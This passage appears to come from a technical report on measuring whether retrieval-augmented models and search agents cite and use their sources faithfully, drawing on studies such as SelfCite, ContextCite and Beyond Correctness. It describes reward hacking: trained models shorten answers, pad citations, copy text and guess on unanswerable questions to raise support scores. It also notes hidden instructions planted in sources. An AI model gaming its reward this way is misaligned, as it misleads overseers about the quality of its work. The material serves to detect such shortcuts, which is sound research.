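| Gemma-2-Skywork 27B | 80,000 | 23.2 | 59.7 |
| RAGferee 24B | 4,000 | 81.6 | 75.2 |

The general models usually rated an unsupported answer above a warranted refusal, so they would probably have rated a model as improved if training had taught it to guess. Judges that write out their verdicts have a similar weakness, which Coman and colleagues attribute to training data that lacks refusals.

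The team trained its own models on pairs of answers to web search questions. When the passages contained the answer, the preferred response was relevant and accurate to the passages, and the rejected one was either irrelevant or inaccurate. When the passages did not contain the answer, the preferred response was a refusal. Four models trained this way scored 70 to 75%, but only 52 to 57% when the team left the passages out of training. The example answers alone were therefore not enough, and the models had to learn to compare answers with sources. Even the best model ranked a quarter of the pairs wrongly, and it was worse than some general models at judging whether summaries were complete.

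### What the reward leaves out

Simple counts can reveal most of the shortcuts described earlier. The invented figures below show the pattern for a model whose reward rose from 0.62 to 0.88.

| Measure | Before | After | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported sentences, training checker | 74% | 95% | None by itself |
| Supported sentences, held-out checker | 72% | 81% | Confirms only 9 of the 21 points gained |
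| Words per answer | 110 | 58 | The model may be leaving out facts |
| Copy share | 30% | 52% | Support may be rising through copying |
| Citations per sentence | 1.3 | 2.9 | The model may be padding its citations |
| Refusals, answerable questions | 5% | 6% | None |
| Refusals, unanswerable questions | 60% | 21% | The model may be guessing |
| Vacuous sentences | 12% | 25% | Easy sentences may be replacing informative ones |
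| Answer accuracy | 46% | 44% | The content has not improved |

The trained model's answers are half as long and no more accurate, and they contain more copying and twice as many citations per sentence. Together, these changes mean that much of the extra reward probably came from shortcuts. Each change alone could be harmless. Shorter answers are better if the model cut only repetition, and copying is appropriate when readers need exact wording. Refusal rates need separate rows for answerable and unanswerable questions, because the overall rate can stay the same even if the model starts refusing answerable questions and answering unanswerable ones.

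A designer should decide before training how much change to tolerate in each measure, because limits chosen afterwards can easily favour the preferred method.

*RSAT* shows why output length should also be measured. During reinforcement learning, outputs shrank from about 250 tokens to between 71 and 211, depending on the model. The example answers used for fine-tuning had three or four reasoning steps, but some of the trained models wrote only one. *RSAT* attributes the shortening to the restraint term. Averaging the scores over the steps may also have contributed, because a model's score doesn't drop if it writes only the step that is easiest to support. *RSAT* does not settle whether the outputs had become too short. A support score can't be used to determine this, because it covers only the steps the model wrote.

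### Swapping the citations

The next step is to replace each citation with a random passage from the same search results and score the answers again with the held-out checker. If support falls from 81% to 15%, the score depends on which passage the model cites. If it falls only to 70%, either the checker is too lenient or most of the passages support the same sentences.

The second explanation often applies on some question sets. Khan and Bhuyan found that for 37% of their questions from Natural Questions, all five retrieved passages came from a single document. A swap may change little in such cases, so the test works best on questions whose passages come from different documents.

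Swapping also provides a baseline. In *RSAT*, replacing the cited cells with random ones would show whether the fine-tuned models' support score of 22% was better than chance.

Random swaps are easy to detect, however, and real citation errors are often near misses. When *SelfCite* trained a model to prefer its original citations over randomly shifted ones, citation F1 on HotpotQA fell from 64.1 to 41.6. The paper attributes the drop to random shifts being unlike the model's own mistakes. A second swap, using the uncited passage most similar to the cited one, would be a harder test.

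### Removing the source

Swapping tests whether the cited passage supports the sentence better than others would. It doesn't show whether the model relied on that passage when writing. Wallat and colleagues give two conditions that a faithful citation must meet:

- If the relevant information in the cited passage changes, the model should change its statement or draw on different evidence, which may include its memory.
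- If irrelevant documents are added and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

Their planting experiment tests the second condition. To test the first, a designer can remove the cited passage and ask the question again. Suppose a model answers that builders completed the Eiffel Tower in March 1889 and cites passage A. Without passage A, the model could respond in several ways.

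| Response without passage A | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Refuses, or gives a different date | The model relied on passage A |
| Gives the same date and cites another passage that contains it | The sources overlap, so the test is inconclusive |
| Gives the same date and cites a passage that doesn't contain it | The model remembered the date and attached a citation |
| Gives the same date without a citation | The model knows the date, but may still have used passage A the first time |

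Editing the passage can settle some of the unclear cases. If passage A is edited to say March 1890 and the model repeats that date, it is using the passage. If it still writes 1889 and cites passage A, the citation is wrong as well as unfaithful. Neither test proves that a citation is faithful, because Wallat and colleagues' conditions are necessary but not sufficient.

Any test that edits the sources also needs a control run without the edit. In one version of their experiment, Khan and Bhuyan took words from one sentence of an answer and planted them in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. The model therefore cited that passage in every control run. With the planted words, it cited the passage somewhere in the new answer in 79 to 90% of cases, which would look like widespread unfaithfulness without the control. When they counted only citations attached to the sentence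 the words came from, planting the words raised the citation rate by 11 to 20 percentage points.

### Measuring reliance with probabilities

Comparing regenerated answers is a coarse test, because the wording may change for unrelated reasons. A more sensitive method keeps the original sentence and measures the probability the model assigns to it when parts of the sources are removed.

In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) removed random sets of source sentences and fitted a simple formula that gives each sentence a weight for its effect on the probability of the generated statement. A statement usually depends on only a few sentences, so most weights are zero and the method needs few runs. In one example with 98 source sentences, 32 runs were enough, whereas removing each sentence in turn would have taken 98.

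ContextCite can find a source that the model misread. If the guidebook says the tower is 324 metres tall and the model writes 342, a support check finds no source that backs the sentence, but ContextCite should point to the guidebook, which shows the designer where the error came from.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested ContextCite on sources containing hidden instructions designed to change the model's response. When such an attack worked, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. These cases are easy because one influence is overwhelming, but unlike ordinary citations, they have a known right answer.

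*SelfCite* turns the removal test into a reward. For each generated sentence, it compares two probabilities:

reward = ln(probability with only the cited text) − ln(probability with everything except the cited text)

Suppose the sentence about March 1889 has a probability of 0.54 when the model is given only passage A and 0.06 when passage A is missing. The reward is ln(0.54 / 0.06) = 2.20. If the model can produce the date without any passage, or another passage gives it, the probability without passage A might be 0.50. The reward is then only 0.08, although the citation is correct. A low score therefore doesn't show that a citation is wrong, and questions about well-known facts make poor tests.

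The paper used this reward to choose the best of up to ten candidate citations for each sentence, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer the chosen ones. Average citation F1 on five sets of questions rose from 73.8 to 77.9, and to 79.1 when the trained model also chose among candidates. This gain holds under a separate judge, since GPT-4o judged the citations and played no part in the reward. Answer accuracy hardly changed, going from 69.6 to 69.8.

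The reward favours longer citations, so without a correction the model learned to cite more text. The average citation grew from 84 to 153 tokens, and precision on HotpotQA fell from 77.9% to 62.9%. To correct this, the team added random nearby sentences to rejected citations that were shorter than the preferred ones, so that length no longer distinguished the two. With this change, the average citation was 106 tokens and precision rose to 82.3%.

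On the same benchmark, ContextCite scored only 68.9, even with 256 runs per statement. GPT-4o judged only whether the cited text supported the statement, so the low score doesn't mean ContextCite is worse at finding what a model relied on.

### Search agents that ignore their results

An agent that searches several times can lose track of its evidence before it writes an answer. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, a study mostly by researchers at Amazon, measured this at three points:

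- Think-search: whether each search query follows from the reasoning before it.
- Information-think: whether the reasoning after a search makes proper use of the results.
- Think-answer: whether the last piece of reasoning supports the final answer. For short answers, a program checks whether the answer appears there.

They tested agents that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score them on the first two measures. The table shows results on HotpotQA, in percent. The second version of Search-R1 had an extra reward for correct formatting.

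| Agent | Correct answers | Think-search | Information-think | Think-answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.3 | 81.7 | 56.4 | 77.4 |
| Search-R1 with format reward | 43.6 | 82.7 | 23.6 | 12.2 |
| ReSearch | 40.6 | 80.8 | 58.6 | 91.2 |

Search-R1 and ReSearch usually searched for what their reasoning called for, but used the results properly in fewer than 60% of cases. Training with the format reward left accuracy almost unchanged but made the reasoning much worse, so measuring only accuracy would not have revealed the problem. The agent trained this way often moved to its next query without discussing what it had found, and kept searching until it reached the limit and had to answer.

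These measures compare pieces of text, so they have the same limitation as a support check. An agent could use a passage without writing about it, or write a sensible summary and then answer from memory.

Xu and colleagues next trained Search-R1 with the second and third measures added to its reward for correct answers, at weights of 0.05 and 0.02. A 14-billion-parameter model, trained to imitate an earlier Claude model's judgements, scored information-think. Its judgements matched those of one of the paper's authors on 91 of 100 examples. The table shows averages over seven sets of questions, in percent.

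| Added reward | Correct answers | Information-think | Think-answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.1 | 60.8 | 80.8 |
| Information-think | 44.7 | 69.7 | 86.9 |
| Think-answer | 43.9 | 65.2 | 86.5 |
| Both | 44.5 | 69.3 | 87.0 |

The largest gain in information-think, from 60.8 to 69.7, is circular, because the model that supplied the reward also scored the test. The separate judge that Xu and colleagues stress was used only in their tests of existing agents. The better evidence comes from scoring each version on measures it was not trained on. Rewarding information-think alone raised think-answer by 6.1 points, and rewarding think-answer alone raised information-think by 4.4. Accuracy also rose slightly, and three further runs with the information-think reward scored 44.2, 44.6 and 44.5.

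The timing of the reward also mattered. In these runs, the added rewards were zero for the first pass through the training data and then increased gradually. When the information-think reward applied from the start, its score reached 76.6, compared with 69.7 in the table, but accuracy was only 43.3. Xu and colleagues call this reward hacking.
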